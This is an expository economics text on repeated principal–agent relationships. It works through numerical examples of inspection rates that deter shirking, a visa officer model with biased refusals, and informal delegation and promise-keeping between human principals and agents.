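Suppose an agent earns a wage of 10 per period, and the effort of working is as bad for him as losing 4. His discount factor is 0.9, so he values a payment in the next period at 0.9 of its amount today. If he keeps working, he gains 6 in every later period, which is worth 6 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 54 today. Shirking saves him 4 now. If an inspection always reveals shirking and the principal then dismisses him, a probability of inspection of at least 4/54, or 7.4 per cent, is enough to deter him.

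If the principal promises the agent that he can stop working after he passes an inspection and still draw his wage, the agent's future is worth 90 instead of 54. An inspection rate of 4/90, or 4.4 per cent, is then enough. Permanently raising his wage to 14 would have the same effect.

These low rates depend on the agent's patience. With a discount factor of 0.5, his future in the job is worth only 6, so the principal has to inspect two-thirds of the time. Below 0.4, he would not work even if the principal inspected every time.

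### A biased agent who has to learn the state

Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Trust with Evidence*, studies a long relationship with an agent who may neglect his research and also favours one decision. His example is a visa officer who has to read each file carefully to find out whether the applicant qualifies, and who may be prejudiced against some nationalities. Suppose the officer likes to refuse applicants. Each period has four steps:

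1. The immigration authority dismisses the officer or keeps him at a fixed wage.
2. The officer secretly decides whether to study the file. If he does, he learns whether the applicant qualifies and has evidence to prove it.
3. He approves or refuses the application, and the authority sees which.
4. The authority decides whether to inspect. If it does, the officer has to show his evidence.

The authority dismisses the officer if he has no evidence or if his decision contradicts the evidence he has. The authority can learn from the inspection only what the officer himself has found out, and neither side sees the eventual results of a decision.

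Ahmadzadeh defines "trust" as the probability that the authority does not inspect. Trust rises with the value the officer expects from the future, because an officer with more to lose needs fewer inspections. The authority always inspects refusals more often than approvals, since the officer is tempted to refuse people who qualify.

The officer's bias determines whether the authority also has to inspect approvals. Suppose half of applicants qualify, and the wage and effort are 10 and 4 as before. If each refusal is worth 2 to him, honest work brings him 10 − 4 + 1 = 7 per period on average. He could get 10 by approving everyone without opening a file, so the authority has to inspect some approvals. As he passes inspections and his prospects improve, the authority inspects both kinds of decision less and eventually stops inspecting approvals.

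### Why a lighter workload always pays

Ahmadzadeh proves that the authority gains by eventually giving a lighter workload to an officer who passes inspections. This holds however little inspections cost and however much harm an idle officer does.

To see why, take an unbiased officer and suppose that the authority promises to let him stop working after he has passed a certain number of inspections. The promise improves his prospects at every earlier stage, so the authority can inspect less at all of them:

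| Inspections he still has to pass | Value today of the future he gains by passing the next one | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 64 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 58 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 7.2% |
| He is never released | 54 | 7.4% |

Ahmadzadeh calls this accumulation of savings "snowballing". The authority bears the loss from an idle officer once, at the end, but saves on inspections at every earlier stage. If the authority adds enough stages, the savings exceed the loss.

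But the gain may be tiny. Suppose a correct decision is worth 16 to the authority and an idle officer guesses right half the time, so the authority loses 8 per period after releasing him. If an inspection costs 30, the authority's total discounted profit without release is 37.8. The best promise of this kind is to release him after four inspections, which raises the profit to 38.3. If an inspection costs 10, the best promise is to release him after eleven inspections, which adds about 0.0002 to a profit of 52.6.

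### Dismissing an officer who has always complied

Now suppose each refusal is worth 10 to the officer. Honest work brings him 10 − 4 + 5 = 11 per period, more than the 10 he would get by approving everyone without reading the files. He wants to study them because evidence lets him refuse some applicants safely, so the authority never needs to inspect approvals.

The authority still has to stop him from refusing applicants who qualify. A wrongful refusal brings him 10 and his future is worth 11 × 9 = 99 today, so the authority can deter wrongful refusals by inspecting 10.1 per cent of refusals. It can reduce this rate by treating his decisions as a sign of good or bad behaviour. If an approval raises the value of his future to 100 and an uninspected refusal lowers it to 98, inspecting 8.2 per cent of refusals is enough.

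An honest officer also has to refuse unqualified applicants, and by chance he may get a long run of them whose files nobody inspects. Each refusal lowers his standing, and the authority inspects him more. If the run continues, the authority dismisses him, although it knows he has done nothing wrong. Ahmadzadeh shows that such a dismissal is certain eventually if the officer's average benefit from justified refusals (here 5) exceeds the cost of his effort (here 4).

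The authority accepts this because the threat of dismissal reduces the need for inspections in many earlier periods. When the bias is weaker, the authority also has to inspect approvals while trust is low. These inspections give it enough control, and it never dismisses an officer who complies.

A stronger bias can still benefit the authority. It makes the officer more willing to do the research, and it makes a lighter workload more attractive to him if he is allowed to refuse anyone he wants when he is not working.

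These results assume that an honest officer can always prove what he found. If he could not, the risk of wrongful condemnation would weaken deterrence, as it does in a single case, and would also make the job worth less to him.

### When the authority cannot commit

In the single-case inspection game, a principal who has deterred every violation wants to stop inspecting. A long relationship gives her a reason to continue. Suppose a public random draw determines when an inspection is due. If the principal skips one, the agent sees this and stops working, and the relationship ends. The principal therefore inspects as long as the relationship is worth more to her than the inspection costs.

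When an inspection costs 30, the authority expects 37.8 from the next period onwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 34 today, which is more than the inspection costs, so the authority carries it out. If an inspection cost 40, the future would be worth only about 27 today, and the authority would skip the inspection.

The authority cannot credibly promise to let the officer stop working permanently and keep his job. An idle officer brings it 8 per period and costs 10, so it would dismiss him as soon as he stopped. He expects this, so the promise is worth nothing to him. The authority can offer him only a lighter workload, and in this example he would still have to work at least a quarter of the time to be worth his wage. If it could commit itself, it would sometimes let him stop working permanently and stay employed.

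A threat of dismissal does not have this problem. An officer who expects to be dismissed does not work, which makes the authority want to dismiss him. The authority therefore still dismisses strongly biased officers who have complied, even when it cannot commit. If it could pay flexible bonuses, it would need neither dismissals nor lighter workloads, because it could reward successful inspections directly and offset the officer's bias by paying him extra for approvals.

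### Delegating without inspections

*Repeated delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2020) studies a principal who can neither inspect projects nor pay the agent. In each period, she either freezes all projects or lets the agent decide whether to adopt one. Only the agent can tell whether the project is good, and he wants to adopt every project, even bad ones. She can reward him for turning down a bad project today only by letting him adopt bad ones later.

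Such promises become harder to keep the longer they are outstanding. If a bad project is worth 1 to the agent and his discount factor is 0.9, turning it down today earns him a favour worth 1.11 next period or 1.23 the period after. The principal can always freeze projects instead of granting the favour, and she will do so if the favour she owes exceeds what the relationship is worth to her. She therefore has to let him use the favour before it grows too large.

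The best arrangements are two-phase budgets under which the agent loses autonomy over time. Lipnowski and Ramos find that the principal later earns less revenue but a higher return on her investment. Ahmadzadeh's visa officer, by contrast, can gain more freedom by proving he complied, at least if his bias is weak. An agent whom nobody inspects cannot prove that a project he adopted was good.

Li, Matouschek and Powell (2014), in *The Burden of Past Promises*, find a similar decline in a firm whose owner cannot see whether the project she prefers is available to her employee. As her promises to him accumulate, the flexible firm becomes rigid and its profits fall.

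### Informal authority

A principal also needs a reason to keep her promise not to overrule the agent. *Relational Delegation*, by Alonso and Matouschek, studies a principal who faces a new agent in every period and cannot formally bind herself. It works out which sets of permitted decisions she can maintain at each level of patience. When the agent's bias is small, some form of threshold is best for almost all distributions of the state.

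In the pollutant case, the legislature is most tempted to overrule the agency when the limit is below the cap of 0.8, because it would then gain 0.04 by correcting the limit for the agency's bias. But if later agencies respond by revealing nothing, the legislature has to fix every limit at 0.5 itself, and its loss on each future case rises from 0.0293 to 0.0833. With a discount factor of 0.9, the added future losses have a present value of 0.486, far more than the immediate gain of 0.04. The legislature keeps its promise at any discount factor above about 0.43.

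Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) observe in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so she can delegate only informally, by making a promise that is in her interest to keep. Their main finding is that what the boss knows affects decisions by changing both the information available and her temptation to break the promise.

For example, suppose a subordinate looks for projects only if his boss promises to approve whatever he proposes. Half of his proposals earn her 6 and the other half lose her 4, so the average proposal is worth 1. A boss who cannot tell good proposals from bad is happy to approve them all, but one who can is tempted to veto a bad one and save 4. If she does, the subordinate stops looking for projects, and she loses his future proposals. With a discount factor of 0.9, those proposals are worth 9 today, so she keeps her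 promise. With a discount factor of 0.75, they are worth only 3, so she vetoes the bad project.

A principal without expertise may find it easier to let an expert decide. If she hires advisers to evaluate his proposals, she can avoid some bad decisions but may lose his trust.

### What ends cooperation

Cooperation that depends on future benefits weakens when either side expects the relationship to end. If there is a 10 per cent chance each period that the agent's job will disappear whatever he does, his effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The value of his future falls from 54 to 26, and the inspection rate needed to keep him working rises from 7.4 to 15.6 per cent. Likewise, when the principal is a legislature, a majority that expects to lose the next election has less reason to honour its promises to an agency.

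A known final date is worse, because in the last period the agent has no future in the job to lose. He therefore does not work, and a principal who foresees this does not employ him. That leaves him with nothing to lose in the period before, and the same reasoning applies back to the start. In practice, people often cooperate until close to the end, but a fixed end date may help explain why reputation did not reduce undertreatment in the 16-round credence-goods experiment.

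An unusually large temptation can also end cooperation in the middle of a long relationship. The agent with a future worth 54 works when a case takes effort worth 4 and the inspection rate is 7.4 per cent. If one difficult case would take effort worth 20, the principal has to inspect it with a probability of at least 37 per cent. If it would take effort worth more than 54, even certain inspection is not enough.

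An employer can restore some of an agent's incentive to work at the end of his career by offering a pension that he loses if an inspection shows he shirked. A pension worth 54 to an official in his last period gives him as much to lose as the wages of an endless career would.
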